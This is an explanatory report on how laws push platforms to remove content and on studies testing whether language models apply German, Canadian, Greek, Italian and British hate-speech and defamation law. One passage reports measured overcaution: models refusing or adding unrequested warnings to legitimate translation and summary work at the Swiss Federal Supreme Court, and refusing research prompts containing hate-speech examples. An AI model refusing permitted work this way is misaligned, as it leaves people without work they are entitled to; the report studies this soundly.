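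Providers judge on the information reasonably available to them, which depends on their size and capacity and on whether people or automated systems make the judgement. An automated system may therefore be required to consider less context than a human moderator would, although borderline cases need that context. The Act does not specify a probability for "reasonable grounds", so nobody can derive a classifier's threshold from it. Ofcom's guidance covers the offences one by one, and Ofcom consulted on an update in March and April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

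The Act lets Ofcom recommend that providers use proactive technology, meaning software that searches for illegal content before anyone reports it, on publicly shared content. Ofcom must consider the technology's accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias. Its first codes recommended matching uploads against known child abuse images and left providers to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. The codes set no required error rate, so two companies can follow the same code with very different thresholds.

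Since July 2025 platforms have also had to keep some lawful material, including pornography and certain violent content, away from children. Adults who haven't passed an age check may get the restricted version, so a classifier that mistakes war reporting for harmful violence can hide news from them. Journalists found posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine restricted on X and Reddit soon after the duty began. These examples show that the problem exists, but the Act doesn't require platforms to publish the samples needed to measure it.

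### France's 24 hours and the EU's one hour

France's Avia law of 2020 would have required platforms to remove manifestly unlawful hate speech and some other content within 24 hours of a user's report. The Constitutional Council struck down this requirement on 18 June 2020, before it took effect, accepting the argument about one-sided incentives without waiting for data.

The Council objected that no judge would be involved and that platforms would have to examine every reported post, regardless of volume. It considered the 24-hour deadline extremely short because some of the offences were legally technical or depended on context. A platform could be punished for its first failure, and the law didn't make clear when it would be excused. The Council concluded that these rules could only encourage platforms to remove reported content whether or not it was manifestly unlawful. Its reasoning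 is close to the break-even argument. The duty never applied, so nobody can test the Council's prediction against French removals.

The Council also rejected a one-hour deadline for websites to remove terrorist content and child abuse images at the authorities' request. The authorities alone would have decided what was unlawful, and a website could not have obtained a judge's ruling within the hour.

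The EU adopted its own one-hour rule in 2021, and it has applied since June 2022. When a national authority sends a removal order, the hosting company has an hour to comply. It can challenge the order in court, but normally has to remove the content first. Because the authority makes the legal judgement, a wrongful removal is usually the authority's mistake. Under a separate duty, a company that an authority has found to be exposed to terrorist content must take further measures against that content. These may include automated tools such as classifiers, but no authority can require them.

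The definition poses a familiar difficulty for such tools because it depends on why an item was published. It includes glorifying terrorist acts in a way that advocates further offences, but excludes material published for journalism, education, art or research. The same propaganda video file can appear on a militant's account and on a newspaper's website.

The regulation requires companies to publish how many items they removed, how many complaints they received, and how often they restored items. As under NetzDG, these counts are poor evidence of whether the removals were correct, particularly since few people may be willing to complain if it means telling the authorities that they posted a terrorist video. The regulation doesn't provide for independent lawyers to check a sample of the removed items. The Commission must evaluate the regulation, including its effect on freedom of expression.

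### Two American laws

FOSTA, passed in 2018, made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and withdrew part of the immunity that American websites have for what their users post. It set no deadline for removing posts and did not require websites to make decisions about individual posts.

Some companies responded by closing whole services. In March 2018, two days after the Senate passed the bill, the classified advertising site Craigslist shut its personals section in the United States, saying that it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Most personal advertisements have nothing to do with prostitution, so the closure suppressed a large amount of lawful speech. But no classifier judged the advertisements, and there are no removal figures or appeals from which to calculate an error rate. Measuring the loss would require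 an estimate of all the advertisements that people would have posted if the section had stayed open.

In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge to the law and read "promote or facilitate" narrowly, as covering aiding and abetting prostitution. The ruling made the term clearer, but it came five years after Craigslist had acted on its own reading.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is narrower. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request, and must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

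A platform can usually see whether an image is intimate, but it cannot see whether the person shown consented, so it has to rely largely on the request. The Act also protects platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. This pushes c_wrong towards zero and so lowers the threshold for removal. A lower threshold may be justified for a victim whose pictures are spreading, since even 48 hours can be too long, but it also makes it easier to get a lawful picture removed with a false request.

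The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, or to let the person who posted the image appeal. As a result, there may not be even the weak evidence that is available under the DSA.

### Reports of child abuse images to the German police

The clearest official count of unfounded suspicions is for child abuse images, a category that most people would consider far less disputed than hate speech. American platforms report suspected images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports with a link to Germany to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). heise online's *Sexual abuse* describes the reports as automated. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 of them, and 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to a press release from Germany's interior ministry, the BKA and the federal abuse commissioner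 (BMI, BKA, UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48 per cent, were not. The irrelevant share was also about half in 2023, when 89,336 reports were relevant (Bundestag, 2025).

Measured against German criminal law, the reports had a precision of about 52 per cent. The published total for the other 48 per cent combines plain mistakes, such as a harmless family photograph, with cases that German law treats differently from the American law under which the companies report. German law exempts, for example, certain consensual images of teenagers that the people involved keep for personal use. The total therefore doesn't show how often the software was wrong. A false positive rate would also require the number of lawful images that the companies scanned, which the police don't have.

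The figure of 52 per cent comes from a first assessment that BKA staff make to find leads for an investigation, and it does not represent convictions either. The office's president said that it forwarded cases from the year's reports to the state authorities about 16,000 times, but a relevant report may contain no usable lead, and one case may combine several reports.

A person whose lawful image leads to a report is harmed even if no charge follows, because a company and two agencies may have handled a private picture. The human check at the BKA limits the harm by stopping many reports before an investigation, but it takes staff time that could go to cases of actual abuse. Meister (2026) found, in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month after the EU law permitting voluntary scanning of messages had lapsed.

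The DSA also requires hosting companies to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A Bundestag paper calls the provision very vaguely worded because it gives only examples of the offences it covers. A company that is unsure whether a post qualifies faces much the same choice as it does with removal, but here the cautious option is to send a user's data to the police.

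Police reports can also be wrong. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, June 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography on the basis of two legal YouTube videos, one of them a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. According to Meister, the police had evidently not checked the videos, and the BKA admitted the error only after journalists asked about it.

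## Do language models apply the statute they are shown?

Most of the systems behind these figures enforce company rules or look for known files. A language model could in principle apply the law directly if a platform or police force pasted § 130 into the prompt. After an amendment, they could paste in the new text instead of relabeling thousands of posts. This works only if the pasted text determines the answer, which it doesn't if the model gives much the same answers with a different law in the prompt.

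### Three levels of German law

Ludwig and colleagues tested this in 2025 on the 150 invented posts that prosecutors had judged under § 130. They used Command R+, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Qwen 2, four models from 2024 that anyone can download. Their prompts drew on three levels of the legal system. At the constitutional level, they asked whether freedom of speech under Article 5(1) of the Basic Law covered the post. At the statutory level, they asked whether the post was criminally relevant under § 130(1), and gave the model the section number alone, the full text or a simplified version. At the case-law level, they added the courts' definitions of terms such as "incitement to hatred", example posts with the correct answers, or both.

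Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so the researchers wrote six versions of each instruction and averaged the results. They let the model answer freely, then asked it to put its answer in a fixed format, because requiring the format from the start can make answers worse. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the models and the legal experts.

| Law in the prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
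|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1), number only | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Article 5(1), full text | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| § 130, number only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| § 130, full text | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| § 130, simplified text | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Court definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Examples | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

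The best model result was 0.41. If half the posts are punishable, a model at that level disagrees with the experts on about 30 posts in 100. The experts' own figure was 0.79, and lay people who had only the statute reached 0.31. The 0.41 overstates how well the models typically did, because it is the highest of 40 combinations of model and prompt (the table leaves out two prompts that only split the question into steps). Someone choosing a combination in advance could easily have ended up near zero.

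Three of the four models did worse with the full text of § 130 than with its number alone, and the fourth, Command R+, did no better. For those three models, the courts' definitions were more useful than the statute's text, which is plausible because the statute doesn't explain what "hatred" means. But no prompt worked well for every model. Definitions and examples together gave Llama 3.1 its best result and Phi-3 one of its worst.

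### Asking about the wrong law

A low kappa could mean that a model applies § 130 badly or that it doesn't apply § 130 at all. To find out which, Ludwig and colleagues asked Command R+ and Qwen 2 whether the same posts were criminal under sections unrelated to hate speech and sections that don't exist. They then compared the answers with the experts' labels for § 130.

| Section named in the prompt | Subject | Command R+, number only | Command R+, full text | Qwen 2, number only | Qwen 2, full text |
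|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 130 | Incitement to hatred | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| § 120 | Freeing prisoners | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| § 123 | Trespass | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| § 300 | Serious bribery in business | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| § 324 | Water pollution | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| § 400 | Does not exist | 0.40 | – | 0.37 | – |
| § 1000 | Does not exist | 0.41 | – | 0.36 | – |

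When the prompt named § 324, the section on water pollution, Command R+ labelled tweets criminal in roughly the pattern in which prosecutors label them incitement. Its agreement with the prosecutors (a kappa of 0.48) was higher than when the prompt named the correct section. Tweets do not pollute water, so a model that applied § 324 correctly would have answered "no" for all 150 and had a kappa of exactly 0.

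That last detail may be partly noise, because with 150 posts, chance alone can move a kappa by about 0.14 in either direction. But chance can't explain why all six wrong numbers gave results so far above zero. Evidently the number in the prompt had little effect on the answer, and the model was sorting the posts by some general notion of criminal or hateful speech, which is an extreme form of scope drift.

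A more charitable explanation is that the models treated "§ 123" as a slip and answered the question the post seemed to raise, as a person who doesn't know the code by heart might. That explanation doesn't work when the prompt includes the full text of the statute. With the full text, Command R+'s kappa fell sharply, to between 0.03 and 0.07. Qwen 2 changed much less. Given the full text of the water pollution offence, its kappa with the incitement labels was still 0.34, higher than with the text of § 130 (the paper gives 0.29 for that prompt in this comparison and 0.20 in its main results).

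Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the models can identify the broad subject of a legal text but struggle with its finer terms. This fits the results for Command R+ but somewhat overstates Qwen 2's ability. Even for Command R+, a kappa near zero shows only that its answers no longer followed the incitement labels, since a model that found trespass at random would also score about zero.

### Protected and punishable at once

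The researchers also compared each model's answers about free speech with its answers about § 130. They counted a contradiction when a model treated a post as both protected and punishable, or as neither. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce contradictions on 50 per cent of posts. Command R+ contradicted itself on 60 per cent of posts when the prompts gave only the provision numbers and on 34 per cent when the prompts gave the texts. For Qwen 2, the rates were 27 and 38 per cent respectively.

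Not every such pair is a contradiction in law. The prompts quoted only the first paragraph of Article 5, which grants freedom of expression, and not the second, which lets general laws limit it. A lawyer could therefore say that a hateful opinion falls under Article 5(1) and that § 130 validly punishes it. "Neither" is also possible, since a post can be an unlawful insult without being incitement. These rates are therefore weaker evidence of confusion than the wrong-law test, although Command R+ is unlikely to have been drawing these distinctions on 60 per cent of the posts.

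### Violence is easier than hatred

When Ludwig and colleagues asked about each part of the offence separately, the models did best on the parts with the clearest wording. On calls for violence, kappa reached 0.68 for Qwen 2 and 0.52 for Command R+ when the prompt included the courts' definition. On incitement to hatred, it never exceeded 0.05, with or without definitions and examples. It also mostly stayed below 0.1 on insult, malicious maligning and defamation, the acts in the provision's second alternative.

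Lay readers had shown the same gap between violence and hatred. If incitement is as rare in these 150 posts as in the full dataset, the figure depends on a handful of answers. Still, adding the definition barely changed it. A trained lawyer who reads "hostility beyond mere rejection or contempt" knows which earlier cases to think of, but the models seem to have got little from the phrase.

The models identified the targeted group better when they didn't have to use legal categories. Qwen 2 scored 0.31 when asked to sort the group into the statute's categories, and 0.51 when asked to pick out the words that named the group, which the researchers then checked against a list. Command R+ scored 0.15 and 0.34 on the same tasks. Sorting requires a legal judgment, such as whether Syrians form a section of the domestic population, rather than just finding the word "Syrians" in a sentence.

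### Canadian, Greek, Italian and British law

Two older studies found similar problems outside Germany. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) gave models of that time eleven definitions of hate speech from Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes and five platforms' policies. Ten law students labelled the posts, and in the first round they considered only 22 of 488 to be violations. They rejected some that earlier datasets had labelled as hate. In one of these, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to a person who can be deported at will. The students considered this a discriminatory view about immigrants, but not hate speech in law.

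GPT-3.5 found nearly every violation of the individual definitions (recall of 96.5 per cent), but its precision was only 30 per cent. When it was also prompted to give reasons, its precision fell to 19 per cent. GPT-4, in a single run that included reasons, did best, with a precision of 44 per cent and a recall of 68 per cent. Its reasons were often poor. For a comment that women are objects and that a man can simply buy another one, GPT-4 cited the section on advocating genocide, even though its explanation described nothing that serious.

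Nine of the eleven definitions prohibit very similar conduct and differ mainly in the groups they protect. A model can therefore score reasonably well on those nine without telling them apart. The genocide section is one of the few that require something different, so the mistake there is better evidence than the average scores of whether the model applies the statute it is shown.

*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts that included the law with prompts that didn't. Three people trained in criminal law, criminology or European law judged 100 hateful tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. Each tweet's label was the number of them who thought it prosecutable. Two 2024 models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 70B, then predicted that number.

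Without examples in the prompt, adding the law reduced the average error in three of the six combinations of model and country and increased it in the other three. The errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.94, all higher than always answering 0 would have given (0.76 for Greece and Italy, 0.68 for Britain). Adding labelled examples reduced the errors considerably. Korre and colleagues conclude that the models often failed to use the law in the prompt and relied on what they had learned in training. The human labels were also unreliable, particularly for Greek law, where average agreement between the experts was only 0.19.

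### Reacting to the subject

A likely cause of scope drift is that some models react to sensitive subjects whatever the question. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) asked models whether statements were hateful, without showing them any law. Llama 2 and Mixtral labelled many harmless statements as hate speech, especially when they mentioned a minority and an unpleasant event. A typical statement of this kind was a news line about vandals who had targeted a Black woman's home. GPT-3.5 was more balanced.

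The same study tested three ways of measuring a model's confidence: asking for a percentage, repeating the question, and using the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. With each method, the scores fell within a narrow range, however hard the dataset was. A platform could hardly use such scores to pick out borderline posts for human review. Zhang and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and newer models' scores may vary more.

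Safety training can also lead a model to refuse the task. Ludwig and colleagues often got refusals when their prompts contained extra examples of hate speech, which partly explains the very low scores for those prompts. In June 2026, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues measured this problem in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* for work at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. They call refusals and unrequested warnings in response to such legitimate work "over-alignment".

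One study turned 100 passages from published criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences or the abuse of minors, into 5,200 requests in four languages. GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7 per cent of requests for summaries and Llama 3.3 refused 7.2 per cent. Gemma 4 almost never refused but added a warning to 26.5 per cent of its translations. Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6 per cent of requests to translate passages into French and 1.9 per cent of requests to translate the same passages into German. About 27 per cent of the variation in refusals was random, so the same request could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

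The study shows that several models from 2024 to 2026 still respond to what a text is about when the task calls for something else. It doesn't show that they misapply statutes, because nobody asked them for a legal judgement. A moderation system has to handle a model's refusal somehow, and if it treats refusals as grounds for removal, it could remove a victim's account of an attack or a newspaper's report of a trial.

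### The German competition of 2026

The largest recent test of models on German criminal law is GermEval 2026, a competition in which research teams build classifiers for the same posts. *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025) describes the first edition, which had three subtasks. KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (2026) lists four for the second: calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, approving statements about violence, and the defamatory offences in §§ 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code. Zufall and Ludwig were among the organisers. Only the defamation subtask requires classifiers to decide directly whether a tweet meets the standard of a criminal offence, and none of the four subtasks covers § 130.

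The tweets come from a right-wing extremist network. Of the 3,263 training tweets for defamation, 415 (12.7 per cent) counted as criminal. The organisers scored entries by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the F1 scores for criminal and lawful tweets, even though criminal tweets are much rarer. A program that labelled every tweet lawful would score about 47 out of 100.

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that came first in all four subtasks and scored 83.0 on defamation. The system takes a majority vote among nine models that the team trained further on the labelled tweets. The team also tried prompting without further training, using prompts optimised by a program. Further training beat prompting on every subtask for all five models they compared, and it raised the defamation score of the largest, which has 128 billion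 parameters, by 13 points.

A score of 83 shows that models can learn to reproduce legal labels fairly well. But the winning system learned what counts as defamation largely from those labels, so the result doesn't show that models apply a statute they are given. If Parliament narrowed § 185, the team would need new labels. All the tweets also come from one network, so the models may have partly learned how people in that network write.

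Another entry, *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026), comes closer to repeating the experiment of Ludwig and colleagues on a newer commercial model. GPT-5.5 scored 44 when the prompt gave only the titles of the defamation sections, slightly worse than a program that calls everything lawful, and 72 when it gave step-by-step legal questions and examples. The improvement suggests that detailed law helps newer models, but the second prompt added the legal questions and the examples together, so either could be responsible.

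### Newer models and written platform rules

The most encouraging results for recent models concern platform rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) tested models with different amounts of the social network Bluesky's policy. With only short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Detailed rules on what each category includes and excludes roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. With the complete policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on a random sample of posts and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system.

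These models respond to the rules in the prompt, and their answers generally improve. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts in the sample were violations, so a few answers can noticeably shift the scores. Platform rules are also written to be applied quickly and spell out exceptions that § 130 leaves to the courts.

Llama Guard, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content, had an F1 of 0.14, far below the 0.44 of the general model it is based on. Supplying the full policy did not close the gap. Its training had fixed a list of harms that the prompt could hardly change. A company that buys a dedicated safety classifier and pastes in a statute may get the same result.

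Majumdar and colleagues also asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the rules behind their decisions. Each cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. When the two disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions to it, as two courts might. But the rules a model cites, like any reasons it gives, may not be what determined its decision.

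### A test for current models

No study of a model newer than Command R+ and Qwen 2 appears to have included the wrong-law test, which exposed the problem by swapping in a law that should have changed the answer. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with Article 5 on the leading models of late 2026 either. The results for the two older models therefore can't establish how the leading ones behave, although the gains with detailed rules suggest that they would do better.

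Water pollution is an easy control, and a good current model may well pass it. Telling two similar laws apart would be a harder test. For instance, § 130 and Zufall et al.'s EU-based scheme can give different answers about a call for violence against refugees in general. Italy's hate speech law doesn't cover gender, so a tweet inciting violence against women could be prosecutable in Britain or Greece but fall outside the Italian provision. A model that applies the law in its prompt should change its answer in such cases when researchers swap one law for the other.

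An ordinary accuracy score would barely drop if a model ignored the statute it was shown. Suppose lawyers judge 100 posts under two laws, and the correct answer differs for only 10 of them. A model that always applies the first law, whichever one the prompt contains, gets 100 posts right under the first and 90 under the second. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, even though it gets all 10 posts wrong where the second law requires a different answer.

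## Does splitting an offence into steps reduce false alarms?

When a model gets a whole statute in one prompt, it is hard to tell which element of the offence decided the answer, or whether any did. A developer can instead ask about one element at a time and let ordinary code draw the conclusion. Separate questions about whom a post attacks and what it urges people to do are meant to keep the model from labelling the post criminal merely because it is nasty.

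### A tree of yes-or-no questions

Von Cossel tested a method of this kind called Rulemapping. A legal expert draws the offence as a tree whose branches end in yes-or-no questions, such as whether the post calls for violence. A language model answers each question using a short note on the case law and legal commentary for that element of the offence. A program, rather than the model, then combines the answers with AND and OR to determine whether the post is a crime.

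The "German potatoes" post, which calls for ethnic Germans to be wiped out, goes through the tree like this:

(punishable act) AND (protected target) AND (suited to disturb the public peace)

yes AND yes AND no = no

The third element fails because, on von Cossel's reading, a majority doesn't face a realistic threat of exclusion. A model that gives a single overall verdict might let the violent wording outweigh this element, but the program can't.

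*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) applied a similar design to the rule against hearsay. The model answers questions such as whether somebody made a statement out of court, and a logic solver works out whether the statement is hearsay. In one variant, the model also answered the opposite question, whether the statement was made in court, which makes contradictory answers easy to spot.

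Requiring a yes to every question (AND) should reduce false alarms. Suppose a model answers each of three required questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It flags a lawful post that fails one element about 8 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), and one that fails two elements less than 1 per cent of the time. But it catches a punishable post only if all three answers are right, which happens 73 per cent of the time. Requiring only one yes (OR) increases false alarms. If there are five questions, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a mistaken yes, the model flags a lawful post 41 per cent of the time.

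### Six models and 868 posts

A legal researcher who had not specialised in § 130 built the tree in about three hours, then spent another four or five refining it on about 50 posts that were not in the test. Von Cossel compared it with two kinds of prompt on six language models from 2024 and 2025. The plain prompt named § 130(1) and asked the model to answer y or n. The long prompt added the statute, definitions of its elements and an explanation of how they combine. It also told the model to work through the elements in the style of a German legal opinion.

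The test used the 868 posts on which the two lay annotators had agreed.

| Model | Plain: precision | Plain: recall | Long: precision | Long: recall | Tree: precision | Tree: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
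| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

With the plain prompt, every model caught nearly all the punishable posts, but most of the posts it flagged were lawful. The tree more than doubled the precision of the three best models, with a small or moderate loss of recall. The published figures imply that about 80 of the 868 posts counted as punishable. By that estimate, GPT-4o caught about 73 of them with the plain prompt and also flagged about 124 lawful posts. With the tree, it caught about 67 and flagged about 14 lawful posts.

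The long prompt did not help reliably. Precision rose for four models, but never above 0.49, and Mistral Large reached that figure only by missing many more punishable posts. In a long free-form answer, nothing forces the verdict to match the model's findings on the elements. The results support von Cossel's view that the fixed structure mattered more than the extra legal material. But the model also answered the tree's questions separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that and how much from the program's logic.

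He attributes the false alarms to scope drift, in which a model judges whether a post is offensive rather than whether it is illegal. His best example is Holocaust denial, which Germany punishes under § 130(3). The prompts asked only about § 130(1), but most of the models flagged Holocaust denial posts when prompted directly, sometimes because a post merely mentioned denial. The tree's narrower questions make this mistake less likely.

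Von Cossel's explanation, the shortage of illegality labels in training data, is plausible, but his experiment varied the prompts and not the training, so it can't confirm the cause. Not all models err towards false alarms, either. Korre and colleagues found their models rather cautious about labelling a post prosecutable. A tree that adds further conditions could make a cautious model miss even more prosecutable posts.

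### What the test could not check

The public-peace element keeps the "German potatoes" post from being an offence, but the reference labels, which follow the EU scheme, don't take that element into account. Zufall and colleagues list "deutsche Kartoffel" (German potato) among the terms for a nationality or origin, and their scheme treats a call for violence against a group defined that way as punishable. If a model using the tree cleared the post, as von Cossel's analysis requires, it would be marked as having missed an offence wherever the label followed the scheme.

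It is also unclear how broad the labels are. Zufall and colleagues count 40 punishable posts in the whole dataset, after a legal expert settled the annotators' disagreements. Von Cossel's test has about 80, twice as many, from fewer posts. He derived his labels from the annotators' answers about individual elements, so the totals need not match, but this makes his scores hard to compare with other results on the same data.

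Leaving out the 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed probably made the test easier, because these are likely to include many borderline cases. A second test used 102 posts labelled by a lawyer. GPT-4o with the tree caught 8 of the 9 punishable posts and raised 5 false alarms. With the plain prompt, it caught all 9 but raised 16 false alarms. The tree again reduced false alarms, but its precision was only 0.62. With only nine punishable posts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between about 52 and 99 per cent. The lawyer used the same labelling scheme as the lay annotators, so this test doesn't check the public-peace element either.

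How well the tree works still depends a lot on the model. GPT-5 mini's recall fell from 0.97 with the plain prompt to 0.14 with the tree, and it flagged only one of the lawyer's posts, which was a mistake. One wrong "no" on a required element is enough to clear a punishable post, and it isn't clear from the published scores which question caused the drop. A developer who switches to another model would therefore have to test the whole tree again, even if no question had changed.

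Von Cossel works for both a Max Planck Institute and the Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method, and he ran the experiments on its proprietary software. He has published the models' answers for every post, so others can recalculate the scores. No independent team has yet repeated the test with its own tree and with labels that include the public-peace element.

### Why steps did not help earlier models

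Ludwig and colleagues had also split § 130(1) into questions, asking four older models about the target group and then about the conduct. Agreement with prosecutors (Cohen's kappa) was 0.21 for Command R+, 0.20 for Qwen 2 and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 and Phi-3. All four had done better when the prompt gave only the section number. Adding the courts' definitions to the steps improved every model's result, but only Llama 3.1 then did better than it had with the section number alone.

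The rule for combining the answers probably contributed to the false alarms. A post counted as punishable if it targeted a protected group and met any one of five descriptions of conduct: inciting hatred, calling for violence, insulting, slandering or disparaging. The models were reliable only on calls for violence. For a post that targeted a protected group, one wrong "yes" on any of the other four was enough to make it count as punishable, and there was no question about the public peace that could have ruled it out.

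Ludwig's team also used only the invented posts, whereas two-thirds of the full dataset consists of ordinary tweets, many of them abusive but hardly any punishable. The plain prompt's false alarms in von Cossel's test may have come largely from such tweets, which a question about the target or the conduct can often rule out. The invented posts produced fewer false alarms that such questions could easily remove.

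An older experiment by Zufall and colleagues found the opposite. They trained one classifier to predict directly whether a post was punishable, and others to predict the individual elements of the offence, whose outputs they combined in a tree. The direct classifier had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. The tree had a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.43, so it found more offences but raised more false alarms. The direct classifier was trained on very few punishable examples and rarely flagged anything, whereas von Cossel's models flagged far too much when prompted directly. Whether steps reduce false alarms seems to depend on whether the model flags too much or too little without them.

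### Six steps for insult and defamation

Sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code cover insult, defamation and intentional defamation. Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From legal to technical concept*, turned these offences into a series of yes-or-no decisions, and found that most of the tweets people considered offensive were not criminal. Gnadt and colleagues describe the scheme as six questions:

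1. Does the post target a living person, a specific group or a body such as a company?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it mainly a value judgement, rather than a factual claim?
4. Is it an abusive insult, which breaks a taboo and serves only to defame?
5. Does it contribute to a topic of public interest?
6. Is it abusive criticism, meant mainly to offend?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the post is lawful. If the first three answers are yes, an abusive insult is punishable. Otherwise, the answers to the last two questions must be weighed against each other. Public interest counts in favour of free speech, and abusive criticism counts against it.

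Gnadt and colleagues tested several ways of presenting this law in the 2026 GermEval competition, using 3,263 tweets, of which 415 counted as criminal. Their results for Gemma 4 26B, the best of the four open models they prompted, help separate the effect of the steps from the effect of examples.

| Law in the prompt | No examples: precision | No examples: recall | Eight similar examples: precision | Eight similar examples: recall |
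|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section numbers and title | 0.299 | 0.670 | 0.380 | 0.713 |
| Short description of the offences | 0.347 | 0.807 | 0.411 | 0.773 |
| Six steps in one prompt | 0.353 | 0.764 | 0.445 | 0.740 |
| Six steps as separate questions | 0.329 | 0.683 | 0.451 | 0.506 |

The steps helped, but much less than in von Cossel's test. Without examples, six steps in one prompt raised precision from 0.299 to 0.353, and a short paragraph describing the same law did almost as well. Adding examples raised precision more. The best set-up in the study's main comparison combined the six steps with examples, but more than half of the tweets it flagged were lawful.

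Asking the six questions separately hardly changed this model's precision, which was expected to rise, and cut its recall to 0.506. The drop in recall is consistent with the design, since a tweet has to pass several questions before the program labels it criminal. Separate questions were still the best method for the other three models, all of which were weaker.

GPT-5.5 improved far more, from a macro-F1 of 0.440 to 0.716. With the titles alone, it caught all 415 criminal tweets but also flagged about 1,750 lawful ones, so it flagged two-thirds of the collection. With separate steps and examples, it caught about 310 and wrongly flagged about 440. This is the clearest evidence that a much newer model still flags too much when a prompt only names the offence. Gnadt and colleagues switched off the open models' reasoning modes and accepted only one-word answers, so models that reason at length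 before answering might do better.

The human labellers used the same six-step scheme, so a prompt that contains the steps gives the model their instructions. A higher score therefore shows that the model follows the scheme more closely, but the model is applying the law better only to the extent that the scheme states the law correctly.

Training on labelled tweets changed the kind of error made by Gemma 4 E4B, a small model. Given the six steps without examples, it had a precision of 0.174 and a recall of 0.892. After further training with the same steps, its precision was 0.702 and its recall 0.431, so it missed more than half of the criminal tweets but was usually right about those it flagged. Steps alone therefore don't determine whether a system flags too much or too little. The competition's winner, the system by Steigerwald and colleagues, used no such steps.

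### Screening or final decisions

False alarms are acceptable in a screening tool that misses little, because a person reviews the posts it flags. A system that deletes posts by itself needs high precision. Von Cossel suggests using a plain prompt to screen everything, the tree to check what the prompt has flagged, and an expert to review the rest.

As a rough estimate from his figures, o1 with the plain prompt would flag about 235 of the 868 posts, including all 80 punishable ones. If Mistral Large with the tree then made the same errors as in the test, about 83 posts would reach the expert, of which 71 would be punishable. The expert would have far less to read, but would never see the other 9 punishable posts. The combined system can't catch more than the tree does alone, but it would cost less because the tree, which needs several model answers per post, would have to process only about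 a quarter of the posts.

Gnadt and colleagues also recommend their systems for screening rather than unsupervised moderation. With their best prompted set-up, a reviewer would read about 690 tweets instead of 3,263 and find 307 of the 415 criminal ones. About a quarter of the criminal tweets would never reach a person, and the best set-ups for the other models missed up to 57 per cent. GPT-5.5 given only the titles missed none, but it cut the reading by only a third. There is also less reason to search automatically for insult, because prosecutors usually act only if the victim asks them to.

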